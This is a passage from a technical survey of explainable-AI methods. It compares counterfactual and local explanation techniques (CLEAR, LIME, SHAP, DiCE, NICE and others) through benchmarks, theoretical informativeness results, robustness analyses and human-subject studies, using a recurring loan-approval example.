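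White and d'Avila Garcez tested CLEAR and LIME on five data sets, with 100 cases from each and 20 repetitions. The table shows how often the fidelity error was below 0.25.

| Method | Adult | Iris | Diabetes | Credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, boundary points used only for checking | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, boundary points also used for fitting | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |
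| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |

The first row is the fairer comparison with LIME, because in the second row CLEAR fits its regression to the same boundary points that are later used to test it, so some of the improvement is automatic. Even in the first row, CLEAR averages 62%, against 20% for LIME. LIME was not designed to estimate distances to the boundary, but a reader who uses its weights to work out what to change relies on such estimates.

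The tests also show that the usual measures of fit are a poor guide to how well a regression locates the boundary. On the credit data, LIME's regressions classified over 94% of the cases correctly, but their estimates for the explained cases were off by an average of eight percentage points, enough to misplace the boundary. In one experiment on the Adult data, CLEAR's own regressions explained 97% of the variation in their samples, yet only 59% of their distance estimates were within the limit.

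CLEAR needs over 50,000 queries and roughly half a minute per explanation. The regressions behind these results could have up to 14 terms, and limiting them to eight on the Adult data reduced fidelity from 80% to 35%, so a version short enough for most applicants to read would often be wrong.

Another limit of CLEAR is that it looks for boundary points by changing one feature at a time. In the loan example, no single change reverses the rejection at (3, 5), so CLEAR would find no boundary points there and could neither test nor correct its regression. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest adding boundary points found by changing several features at once, which any of the counterfactual searches described earlier could supply.

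### What an explanation rules out

CLEAR measures whether an explanation is accurate. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much even a perfectly accurate explanation reveals about the model. They later retitled the paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

They start with a class of functions F that the model might be, given what the recipient already knows. The decision at x rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it makes the remaining class strictly less complex. They measure this with the Rademacher complexity, which is higher the better a class can match random labels:

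Rₙ(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

The xᵢ are n random inputs, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is 1 if the functions in the class output only +1 and −1 and, for every possible set of labels, at least one of them matches all the labels.

In the loan example with n = 1, an approval counts as +1 and a rejection as −1, the applicants are spread evenly, and the bank's rule could be any decision tree, however deep. At first the recipient knows only that the bank rejects (3, 5). Whichever label is drawn for a random second point, some such tree matches it, so the complexity is 1. The recipient then learns that the bank rejects everyone with an income below 5. The random point has such an income 62.5% of the time. Its output must then be −1, which matches the random label only half the time and contributes 0 on average, so the complexity falls to 0.375.

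In this theory, a strong counterfactual is the nearest point with another class, and a weak counterfactual is any point with another class. If the recipient learns that (5, 3) is the nearest counterfactual, they can infer that the bank rejects everyone within 2.83 of the applicant. That disc fills 39% of the space, so the complexity falls to 0.61. If the recipient learns only that the bank approves (5, 3), a deep tree can fit that point and still match any labels elsewhere, so the complexity stays at 1.

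Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for each type of explanation:

| Explanation | Informative with few assumptions about the model? | When informative under stronger assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No, for all differentiable functions | If the slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | No, for trees of any depth | For trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | No, for trees of any depth | For trees of limited depth |
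| Anchor with precision of 100% | Yes | |
| Weak counterfactual | No, for trees of any depth or differentiable functions | For trees of limited depth, or if the score is given and can change only at a limited rate |
| Strong counterfactual | Yes | |

The SHAP result is the least obvious because SHAP uses the model's outputs over much of the input space. When the background data is a whole population, the SHAP values for (3, 5) depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share the applicant's income or debt. Those points form two lines with no area, so a deep tree can give the right outputs along the lines, keep the right average, and still match any labels at a finite number of random points. A tree of limited depth eventually has too few leaves to make these adjustments.

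A limit on depth helps weak counterfactuals in the same way. If the bank discloses that its tree has at most two levels of tests, the tree has at most four leaves. The rejection of (3, 5) takes up one and the approval of (5, 3) another, so at most two remain for everyone else. A limit on how fast the score changes instead shows that points near a counterfactual share its class. If a counterfactual scores 0.2 above the cut-off, and the score changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, every point within 2 units has the same class.

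LIME is not in the table because Günther and colleagues study the exact gradient and treat LIME as an approximation to it. This approximation is reasonable when the sampling is very narrow. For the bank's rule, the gradient is 0 almost everywhere, and LIME's weights in the smallest square are also 0. With wider sampling, LIME's weights depend on the model's behaviour farther away, and the proofs do not directly cover them.

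Most of the searches described earlier, including Becker and colleagues' method, Growing Spheres, DiCE, NICE and ACE, return weak counterfactuals. OCEAN and CF-Maps, which need access to the trees, guarantee the nearest counterfactual for tree ensembles, so Günther and colleagues overstate when they write that practical counterfactuals are never guaranteed to be strong. In the same theory, a box that CF-Maps extracts is a perfect anchor for every input inside it, while a box that Becker and colleagues' method labels from ten samples is an anchor of unknown precision and counts as informative only with some assumption about the model.

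The definition classes an explanation as either informative or uninformative, which can mislead in both directions. With the small scheme in place, the nearest counterfactual is 0.2 from the applicant and guarantees the label of only 0.2% of the space, but it is still informative under the theory. The rule "income below 5" then has a precision of 98%, yet it is uninformative for trees of any depth. Someone who knows that precision can predict rejection for a random applicant with such an income and be right 98% of the time. The measure doesn't capture this because the best-matching function is chosen after the random points are drawn, so even a tiny share of exceptions can fall exactly where they are needed. Similarly, an applicant can work out from SHAP values of −0.07 and −0.07 that the bank approves 14% of applicants, which they may well want to know. Günther and colleagues accept that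 the next step is to measure how much information an explanation carries.

The negative results are still a serious warning about how much we can conclude from one explanation. Günther and colleagues extend them to any number of uninformative explanations. They doubt that current local methods are suitable for audits or for the right to explanation in the European Union's AI Act. They suggest that developers disclose more, such as a limit on the model's complexity or a region in which the explanation stays nearly the same. They prove that, for differentiable functions with limited slopes, adding such a region makes an otherwise uninformative gradient informative.

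Someone would have to verify these disclosures, which may be difficult. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who pool many decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent, and proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries required. Even with full access to a model, an explanation with a guarantee can be hard to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al., 2026) shows that greatly simplified versions of such explanations are NP-hard to find for a single input, which means no known algorithm finds them efficiently in every case. But it gives efficient algorithms for some global versions, and these work on models ranging from decision trees to neural networks.

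## How the counterfactual methods compare in benchmarks

Most of the results described so far come from researchers who compared their own method with a few others. According to Guidotti, these are usually Wachter and colleagues' method and variants of the new method. A benchmark runs many methods on the same data and classifiers and scores them on the same measures. This makes the comparison fairer, although the choice of software, settings and scoring rules still affects which method ranks highest.

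### Fourteen methods on eighteen data sets

In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 data sets, five of them for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. For each of the other 13, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, chose a target class, and explained the test cases that the model had put in another class. They measured plausibility with a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable an input is, given the real data.

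The table summarises the results for the methods that explain one classification at a time.

| Method | What guides the search | Did well on | Did less well on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | a normalizing flow | validity, plausibility, distance | |
| CCHVAE | an autoencoder | validity, plausibility, speed | |
| CADEX | an adversarial attack with constraints | distance, speed | validity when some features are categories |
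| DiCE | gradients and a reward for variety | number of features changed | plausibility |
| CEGP | prototypes | number of features changed | speed |
| SACE | pairs of similar real cases | closeness to real data | distance |
| Artelt | limits on how improbable the result may be | | consistent validity |

No method did best on everything. Speed varied widely, with CCHVAE averaging 11.7 seconds and CEGP, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, averaging 474.

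Furman and colleagues also tested methods that propose the same change to many people. AReS, which looked for one fixed change for everyone, reversed the decision in only 17% of cases in the Adult census data. GLANCE, which can propose a different change for each subgroup, reversed the decision about as often as the methods that explain one person at a time. T-CREx, another method for subgroups, proposed smaller and more plausible changes than GLANCE, but they rarely reversed the decision.

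Both classifiers in the benchmark were differentiable, which suits methods that follow gradients, and the results include running times but no query counts. The results therefore don't show which method an outsider should use on a random forest, or on a model that returns only labels. The plausibility scores also favour PPCEF, because it searches with the same kind of density model that the benchmark uses for scoring. Furman and Zięba helped develop PPCEF and also co-wrote the benchmark. PPCEF scores well on this measure of plausibility, but other measures might rank it differently.

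### Stability and diversity

Guidotti used only four data sets, covering income, recidivism and credit, but measured more properties. He trained a random forest and a neural network on each data set and explained 100 cases per model. He took most of the first group of methods from existing software and programmed the second group himself. The second group included Growing Spheres, a surrogate decision tree, a nearest-neighbour search and a brute-force search that tries a few values of one or two features.

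He asked each method for k counterfactuals and measured their diversity by their average distance from one another. He also measured whether similar people receive similar explanations. If x̄ is the nearest case to x with the same decision, then

instability = [1 / (1 + d(x, x̄))] · (average distance between a counterfactual for x and one for x̄).

If two rejected applicants are 1 apart and their counterfactuals are 3 apart, the instability is 3/2 = 1.5.

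The instability formula penalises variety among a method's counterfactuals. Suppose a method always offers the applicant at (3, 5) the same two options under the bank's alternative rule, (7, 5) and (3, 1). Comparing two identical runs gives four pairs of counterfactuals, with distances of 0, 5.66, 5.66 and 0, so the instability is 2.83 instead of zero. This may partly explain why the two most diverse methods in the first group were also the least stable. DiCE varied most when Guidotti explained the same case again, and a case-based method called CBCE varied most between similar cases.

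| Property | Best in the first group | Best in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Short distance | CEGP, Wachter | Growing Spheres |
| Few features changed | CEM, brute force | brute force |
| Diversity | DiCE, CBCE | surrogate tree, nearest neighbour within a sample |
| Stability between similar cases | CEML | surrogate tree of limited depth |

Some of these goals conflict, since a varied set of counterfactuals has to include some that are farther from the factual. Wachter's method, CEGP and CEM, which return one counterfactual each, produced the most plausible results but often found none. Their averages cover only the cases where they succeeded, so the methods may look better than they are. In the first group, only brute force and CBCE often respected the limits on which features could change.

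Brute force was also the only method in the first group that took less than a minute on average, because by default it changes at most two features. In the second group, most methods took less than 20 seconds. Growing Spheres found close counterfactuals but returned different ones when Guidotti ran it again, because it samples at random. He suggests starting with methods that use values from real cases, which offered the best compromise between similarity, diversity and plausibility.

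The methods gave very different answers for one rejected applicant for a German loan. Brute force, CEML and Growing Spheres each found that the neural network would have approved the loan if the applicant had had no telephone. DiCE proposed several changes at once, including raising the applicant's age from 24 to 35.5. Wachter's method, CEGP and CEM found no counterfactual. Giving up a telephone is absurd advice, but the counterfactual would show the bank's engineers that something in the network is odd.

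Guidotti ran the methods with default or recommended settings, and better settings might have prevented some failures. He averaged the results over data sets and classifiers, although DiCE could explain only the neural networks. The benchmark doesn't cover whether counterfactuals respect causal links between features, because he knew of no way to measure this. He presents his results as a showcase of methods and measures, and the design doesn't support much more than that.

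### What a plausible answer costs

*NICE* compares four versions of its method with six rivals on 40 data sets, each with two classes and at least 500 records. For each data set, every method tried to explain 200 cases from a random forest and 200 from a neural network, for a total of 160,000 attempts. All the methods had access to the training data and the model's scores.

The simplest version of NICE returns the nearest real case of the other class unchanged. The other three versions copy only some of that case's values, to favour sparsity, proximity or plausibility. Among the methods compared with NICE, the What-If Tool also returns the nearest case of another class, CBR is case-based, and CFproto is Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method.

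The table shows average ranks from 1 (best) to 10. In each cell, the first number is for neural networks and the second for random forests. The last column shows how often a counterfactual for one model was also valid for the other model trained on the same data.

| Method | Cases explained (%) | Rank: few changes | Rank: distance | Rank: plausibility | Valid for the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
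| NICE, nearest case | 100 / 100 | 5.2 / 4.7 | 5.1 / 4.6 | 3.1 / 2.9 | 94 / 81 |
| NICE, sparsity | 100 / 100 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 1.9 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 68 / 64 |
| NICE, proximity | 100 / 100 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 4.2 / 4.1 | 69 / 63 |
| NICE, plausibility | 100 / 100 | 3.3 / 3.2 | 3.5 / 3.2 | 3.3 / 2.9 | 81 / 70 |
| What-If Tool | 100 / 100 | 5.3 / 4.9 | 5.3 / 4.9 | 3.1 / 2.9 | 86 / 79 |
| CBR | 63 / 48 | 4.4 / 5.1 | 5.3 / 5.9 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 43 / 40 |
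| SEDC | 78 / 72 | 3.2 / 3.3 | 4.1 / 4.2 | 5.3 / 5.2 | 46 / 50 |
| DiCE | 70 / 63 | 3.7 / 4.1 | 4.9 / 5.5 | 6.6 / 6.4 | 55 / 76 |
| CFproto | 77 / 68 | 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.1 / 4.5 | 5.9 / 6.0 | 44 / 45 |
| GeCo | 49 / 39 | 7.4 / 7.7 | 8.0 / 7.9 | 6.1 / 6.5 | 48 / 42 |

(The paper's text gives GeCo lower coverage than its tables do, at 32% and 36%.)

The four versions of NICE show the trade-off between plausibility and both sparsity and proximity, because they all start from the same real case. Returning that case unchanged gives a counterfactual that is plausible but far from the factual. Copying only some of its values into the factual greatly improves sparsity and proximity but makes the result less plausible. Sparsity and proximity conflicted much less with each other. The methods' ranks on the two were strongly correlated (0.76 to 0.85), and switching between four distance measures made little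 difference.

The ranks make NICE's lead over the rivals look clearer than it is. When a method found no counterfactual, it received the worst rank for that case on every property, so a poor rank for sparsity may reflect many failures instead of many changed features. Finding a counterfactual every time is an advantage, but the first column already shows it. The plausibility ranks use an autoencoder's error, which one version of NICE tries to reduce. The nearest real case also did best on the paper's other plausibility measures, but one of these, the average distance to the five nearest training cases, favors it because it is itself a training case.

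On neural networks, every version of NICE averaged less than a tenth of a second per explanation, while CFproto took 19 seconds and DiCE took 131 seconds. On random forests, the slowest version of NICE took 2 seconds, CFproto took 13 minutes and DiCE took 34 minutes. CFproto and DiCE ran without gradients to make the comparison fair to methods that only query the model. Their times therefore apply to users without access to the model's internals. A bank with its own neural network could use gradients to run both much faster.

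### One method, three verdicts

The three benchmarks use different names for some of the same methods. For example, Keane and Smyth's case-based method looks for two similar real cases with different classes and applies the differences between them to the factual. It is called CBCE in Guidotti's benchmark, CBR in *NICE* and SACE in *CEL*.

| Method | Guidotti | *NICE* | Furman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
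| Keane and Smyth's | usually found counterfactuals; good compromise | often failed; poor plausibility rank | far from the factual; very close to real data |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's | close; often failed | about average on distance; changed many features | changed few features; slow |
| DiCE | diverse; less plausible | about average on features changed; least plausible along with CBR | changed the fewest features; moderately plausible |

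The benchmarks probably disagree about Keane and Smyth's method because *NICE* limited it to two changed features, which is often too few, and gave each failure the worst rank for plausibility. Guidotti's version could change more features, and it changed between three and seven for the German applicant. The differences for the other two methods are harder to trace because the software, classifiers and data all varied. The reports do agree that plausibility is not a strength of DiCE.

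These contradictions make it risky to choose a method from one benchmark. A bank would learn more by testing two or three methods on a few hundred of its own cases, using the measures that matter to its customers.

None of these benchmarks includes a method that divides the input space using queries alone. The most similar method is Guidotti's surrogate tree, which fits its regions to labelled data instead of querying inside each one. The exact regions in the tests by Khouna and colleagues come from the trees themselves. The only evidence on how Becker and colleagues' method compares with its rivals is therefore their own test against Wachter's method.

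A useful benchmark would compare the partition-and-search map with Growing Spheres and ACE on models with two to ten features, counting every query. It would also report the average number of queries per explanation for 1, 100 and 10,000 people, because the map saves queries only when it is reused for many people.

### Combining methods and choosing among their answers

No single method does everything well, so some researchers run several and combine the results. *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2023) presents ECE, which runs ten simple searches chosen at random from three types: brute force, a surrogate tree and a variant of Growing Spheres. Somewhat like a random forest, ECE gives each search a random sample of the known cases and of the features that may change, so the searches tend to produce different candidates.

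ECE then selects up to k candidates that maximise

(number of different neighbours they have) − λ · (sum of their distances from the factual).

A candidate's neighbours are the other candidates most similar to it. Two candidates from the same cluster share most of their neighbours, so choosing the second adds little to the first term. ECE therefore tends to choose a second candidate from another cluster, unless that candidate is too far from the factual.

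ECE had the best average rank of the eight methods tested on the four data sets that Guidotti used for his benchmark. Brute force found closer counterfactuals, and CEML was more stable. The average rank gives every measure equal weight, which may not match anyone's needs. Guidotti and Ruggieri report that ECE's lead is statistically significant, but the test treats results for different values of k as separate evidence. Those results come from the same data and models, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

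In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) run a varied set of existing methods and choose one counterfactual from the results. They first discard candidates that are invalid or change a forbidden feature. They then remove every dominated candidate, meaning one that another candidate at least equals on all criteria and beats on at least one. In their experiments, this removed about 80% of the candidates.

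The last step defines an ideal point that combines the best value found for each criterion, then picks the candidate closest to it. Suppose the applicant at (3, 5) has four candidates under the bank's original rule, and the real customer nearest to each of them is at (7, 1). The two criteria are distance from the applicant and distance from that customer, and smaller is better for both.

| Candidate | Distance from the applicant | Distance from the customer | Distance from the ideal point |
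|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| (6, 2) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| (7, 1) | 5.66 | 0 | 2.83 |
| (7, 3) | 4.47 | 2.00 | removed |

The point (6, 2) is better than (7, 3) on both criteria, which eliminates (7, 3). No candidate has both of the ideal point's values, 2.83 and 0, but (6, 2) comes closest.

Users do not set weights, but the scale of each criterion acts as a weight. If the distance from the customer counts three times as much, the method chooses (7, 1) instead. Stępka and colleagues report that their approach gives the best compromise for a wide range of preferences. All its counterfactuals are actionable because the second step filters out any that are not. For an outsider, the main drawback is the number of queries, because every method in the set makes its own before the selection starts.

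### Near misses and retrained models

A counterfactual that is valid when the applicant receives it can stop working by the time they act on it. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies on the decision boundary. Suppose the applicant at (3, 5) aims for (5, 3), and each value is equally likely to end up slightly above or below its target. Each of the bank's two conditions then fails half the time, so the bank rejects the applicant three times out of four. An applicant who aims for (7, 1) can miss both targets by up to 2 and still get the loan.

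None of the three benchmarks tests this kind of robustness. Guidotti's instability measure instead compares explanations for similar people. Furman and colleagues leave robustness to future work and point to RobustX, a software library for testing counterfactuals under changes to the model and data. Among the methods described earlier, Amoukou and Brunel's ranges held up well when the two researchers added noise to the suggested changes.

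The bank may also replace its model. The last column of the *NICE* table gives some idea of the risk, because it shows how often a second model trained on the same data also gives a counterfactual the desired class. When the first model was a neural network and the second a random forest, this happened for 94% of the counterfactuals that were real cases, but only 68% of those chosen for sparsity. A person who follows the sparser advice is therefore much more likely to be rejected by a new model.

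The test changes the model more than an ordinary update would, since a bank would more often retrain the same type of model than switch from a neural network to a forest. But it trains both models on the same records, whereas a bank usually retrains on newer ones.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual unjustified if no continuous path within its class connects it to a training example of that class. Such a counterfactual may be an artifact of training that no longer holds once the model is retrained.

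Someone with query access and some training cases can check this approximately:

1. Draw many points around the counterfactual and the nearest training example of its class, and query the model on each.
2. Keep the points that have the counterfactual's class.
3. Link any two that are less than a small distance ε apart.
4. See whether a chain of links leads from the counterfactual to the training example.

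The bank's small pocket of approvals, with incomes of 3–4 and debts of 4–4.8, is 1.41 from the main approved rectangle. If the nearest approved customer on record is at (7, 1), no chain with ε = 0.5 can cross the gap, so the counterfactual (3, 4.8) is unjustified. With ε = 1.5, a link could jump over the rejected area and the check could wrongly pass. If ε is too small for the number of sampled points, the chain breaks even where a path exists. With many features, a fine enough sample quickly becomes impractically large.

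The result also depends on the records. If the bank had one approved customer at (3.5, 4.4), the same pocket would count as justified. The check can therefore tell a deliberate scheme from an accident only if the scheme has left a trace in the data.

Becker and colleagues suggested that a coarse map would avoid some unjustified counterfactuals by missing small pockets. In the loan example, this protection is weak. The pocket fills 5% of the applicant's first-round square, so at least one of ten samples lands in it 40% of the time. When that happens, the second round divides the square, and the pocket fills 20% of one of the new regions, where at least one of ten samples lands in it 89% of the time. Overall, about 36% of such maps mark the applicant's own region as uncertain and return a point in the pocket, which is an unjustified counterfactual. Growing Spheres does worse because it almost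 always finds the pocket.

A more careful map does worse, because with 59 samples per region, about 95% of maps find the pocket. The protection comes entirely from sampling errors, which also hide real schemes that could help an applicant.

A more deliberate check could use the stored map, which already links regions that share a border. A program could look for a path from the counterfactual to a region that contains an approved customer, passing only through "approve" and "uncertain" regions. In the loan example, the pocket's region borders only rejected regions, so the program would correctly flag it. With 14 features and one or two rounds of division, however, the regions are so large that many are likely to be uncertain and touch one another, so almost everything might appear connected.

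### Equally accurate models with different counterfactuals

Two models can make the same decisions about every real customer and still have different counterfactuals. Suppose that income and debt add up to 8 for all the bank's customers. The bank's original rule and the alternative, which requires income to exceed debt by at least 2, then approve the same customers, those with an income of 5 or more. No test on real customers can distinguish the rules, because they disagree only about people whose income and debt don't add up to 8. For example, the applicant at (3, 5) could qualify by cutting debt to 1 under the alternative rule but not under the original.

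In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in image and text models. Each model had a pretrained encoder, which turned the input into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier, which assigned a class to that list. They searched for a counterfactual by changing these numbers step by step to raise the score of the second most likely class. The search succeeded if the class changed within a fixed distance and number of steps. For each data set, they compared the two encoders whose accuracy was most similar.

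| Data | Encoders | Difference in accuracy (points) | Difference in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 65 |
| Simple shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 53 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 27 |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 | 19 |
| Film posters and plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 | 15 |

These gaps are hard to interpret because each encoder has its own scale. The same maximum distance may be a large change under one encoder and a small one under another.

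Gemou and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment by keeping the encoder fixed and training the head several times from different random starting points. In 20 of the 23 combinations of data and encoder, accuracy varied by at most 2 percentage points, while the success rate varied by 6 to 59 points. For film reviews with the BERT encoder, accuracy was the same to the nearest point, but the success rate varied by 33 points.

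Some of this variation may come from the search instead of the decision boundary. In the basic search, the length of each step depends on the size of the head's weights. Doubling all the weights and constants in a linear head leaves every decision unchanged, but the search then moves twice as far per step and may succeed within the limit where it failed before. Gemou and colleagues found that the ranking of encoders stayed broadly the same under other search settings, though the step size and maximum distance affected it more. Their results are good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine how easily a search finds counterfactuals, but the exact gaps are weaker evidence of where the boundaries lie.

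The estimated distance to the decision boundary and the distance to training examples of the target class both predicted success better than accuracy did. Using them together gave better predictions than using the distance to the boundary alone. This fits the loan example, where the two rules agree on (5, 3), which lies among real customers, and disagree on (3, 1), which does not.

The experiments used gradients and linear heads, and a changed list of numbers may not correspond to any real image or text. The results mean that a counterfactual is specific to one version of a model, and that the model's accuracy is no reason to expect the next version to share it, but they don't show how often a bank's retrained model would reverse its advice. A bank that gives out counterfactuals should record which version produced them and query the new model before an applicant relies on old advice.

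## What people affected and auditors learn

Benchmarks score counterfactuals on properties such as distance and plausibility. A counterfactual can score well on all of them and still mislead a loan applicant about how the bank decides. Researchers therefore also have to test whether explanations improve understanding, using either real people or a program that stands in for them.

### A simulated reader

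Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE, their method for generating several varied counterfactuals, using a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of a human reader. The classifier stores the factual and its counterfactuals, and gives any new input the class of the closest stored point. The researchers drew 1,000 random points around each factual at each of three radii, and compared the classifier's predictions with the black-box model's decisions. They did the same with the linear model that LIME fits to 5,000 samples.

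The main measure was the F1 score for the counterfactual class, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of points assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's points that the reader finds. F1 is high only if both are high.

On the Adult census data, with four counterfactuals and the smallest radius, DiCE's F1 was 0.44 and LIME's was 0.19. DiCE also scored higher in most other settings. An exception was the Lending Club data with ten counterfactuals and the smallest radius, where DiCE missed many points of the wanted class and scored lower than LIME, although its precision was higher, at 0.61 against 0.19. Counterfactuals generated without DiCE's reward for variety usually did about as well. The scores rose quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough for a reasonable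 idea of the area around the factual.

These results depend heavily on how the simulated reader reasons. Suppose it receives one explanation of the rejection at (3, 5) and then guesses the bank's decisions for applicants spread evenly over the whole input space. The bank uses its original rule, which requires an income of at least 5 and a debt of at most 3.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
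|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest counterfactual, (5, 3) | 28% | 100% | 0.44 |
| A farther counterfactual, (7, 1) | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| LIME's line for the whole space | 100% | 36% | 0.53 |

The nearest counterfactual does worst because a nearest-neighbour reader places the boundary halfway between the factual and the counterfactual, but the counterfactual, (5, 3), is already on the boundary. The reader therefore expects the bank to approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt, which is half of all applicants. More counterfactuals can't correct this, because the reader has only one rejected point and each new approved point can only enlarge the area where the reader expects approval.

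A person who knows that (5, 3) was the smallest sufficient change would probably not make this mistake. Mothilal and colleagues describe the program as a best case of how someone might reason from examples, but it is far from a best case in the loan example. They leave tests with people to later work.

### Predicting the model's decisions

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, ran a similar test with 127 people. They simulated an app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. The app uses five features: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full.

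In the training round, participants guessed the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group saw only the outcome. Everyone then guessed the app's decision in 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The table shows the share of correct predictions over both rounds and the total scores on two questionnaires, where higher is better.

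| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but the difference was only about two correct answers out of 40. (The paper reports this difference as 0.22 standard deviations, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.6.) The causal group did not differ significantly from either other group.

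The questionnaires ranked the groups differently. People were 0.76 standard deviations more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations and trusted the app 0.88 standard deviations more, but neither of the counterfactual group's ratings was significantly higher than the control group's. The causal group gave the lowest ratings, even though its predictions were at least as good as those of people who had no explanation. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that causal explanations were worse than none.

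The experiment's conditions favoured counterfactuals. Each counterfactual changed a single feature, and Warren and colleagues replaced any case in which no single change would have crossed the limit, so they would have excluded the loan applicant at (3, 5). In the second round, they also told participants which feature to consider.

Between the rounds, participants in all three groups improved on gender and stomach fullness but not on units, weight or duration. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters, since gender and stomach fullness each had two and duration had 60. If they are right, features with many possible values, such as income and debt, would be hard to learn about with any type of explanation.

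Warren and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. Each of the 45 participants saw rules with thresholds, examples of earlier cases, or no explanation. People who saw the rules were better at identifying the factor behind the advice, and they rated their own understanding higher than the control group did. But they were not significantly better at predicting the app's advice in new situations. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in the alcohol study, so the two results don't conflict. In a companion experiment, participants tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

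### Learning by trial and error

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) tests whether people can learn from counterfactuals by acting on them. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a decision tree predicts whether the pack grows or shrinks. Each player makes 12 choices. After every second choice, all players see their last two choices and the results, and one group also sees counterfactuals, which are combinations that would have worked better.

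The researchers ran the experiment twice with different players, making growth depend on three plants the first time and two the second. In a third experiment, reported in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), every player received counterfactuals. Half received the closest one, and half received one restricted to combinations in the training data, a common way of making counterfactuals plausible.

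The learning effect in the table below is partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in pack size comes from one group improving faster than the other, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The last two columns give the average number of plants, out of five, that players classified correctly when asked which plants mattered and which did not.

| Comparison | People | Learning effect | Which plants matter | Which do not |
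|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals or none, three plants | 39 | 0.153 | 3.0 or 1.9 | 3.2 or 2.4 |
| Counterfactuals or none, two plants | 43 | 0.444 | 3.2 or 3.0 | 2.8 or 2.9 |
| Closest or plausible | 74 | 0.029 | 2.9 or 3.2 | 3.1 or 3.2 |

In the three-plant version of the game, the packs of players given counterfactuals grew, while every player without them finished with the smallest possible pack. There are 16,807 possible combinations of leaves, and a counterfactual gives the player a better one to copy, so a larger pack doesn't prove that the player understood the game. In the two-plant version, players given counterfactuals had much larger packs but were no better at naming the plants that mattered.

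A loan applicant may only need to copy the counterfactual, since someone who reaches (5, 3) gets the loan without understanding the rule, but an auditor needs to know the rule.

Proximity and plausibility can conflict, and the third experiment compared counterfactuals chosen for each. The researchers expected the plausible ones to help more, but players who received the closest ones had larger packs in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. The two groups' ratings of the explanations did not differ. The researchers suggest that plausibility meant little to people who knew nothing about the aliens, and that small changes may be easier to learn from. An applicant who knows what incomes and debts are normal might benefit more from plausibility.

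The evidence for closeness is also weaker than those late differences suggest. The two groups' averages over the whole game did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded 16 of the 50 players in the plausible group for inattention and similar problems, but only 10 of the 50 in the closest group, so the remaining players may not be fully comparable. Only the plausible group did better than chance at naming the plants that mattered.

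### Better decisions and better ratings

A bank employee who uses a model has to decide when to accept its output, which is a different skill from predicting it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests each. Some participants had no AI, and some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. The others also saw one of four types of explanation: similar cases, feature contributions, a rule or a counterfactual.

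Participants found counterfactuals less understandable but made more accurate decisions overall with them. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also led participants to follow it more often and with less mental effort.

The gain in accuracy is good for the bank, but it may have little to do with understanding the model. An explanation that simply persuades people to agree with the model will improve their decisions as long as the model is usually right. Cau and Spano are also more cautious about the gain in their introduction, where they call it a potential improvement, than in their abstract.

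*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings by 206 people. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether a person could make the changes) and trust (the belief that the changes would bring the desired outcome). Completeness also contributed. Complexity seemed to be independent of the other qualities, and more detail did not necessarily make people less satisfied.

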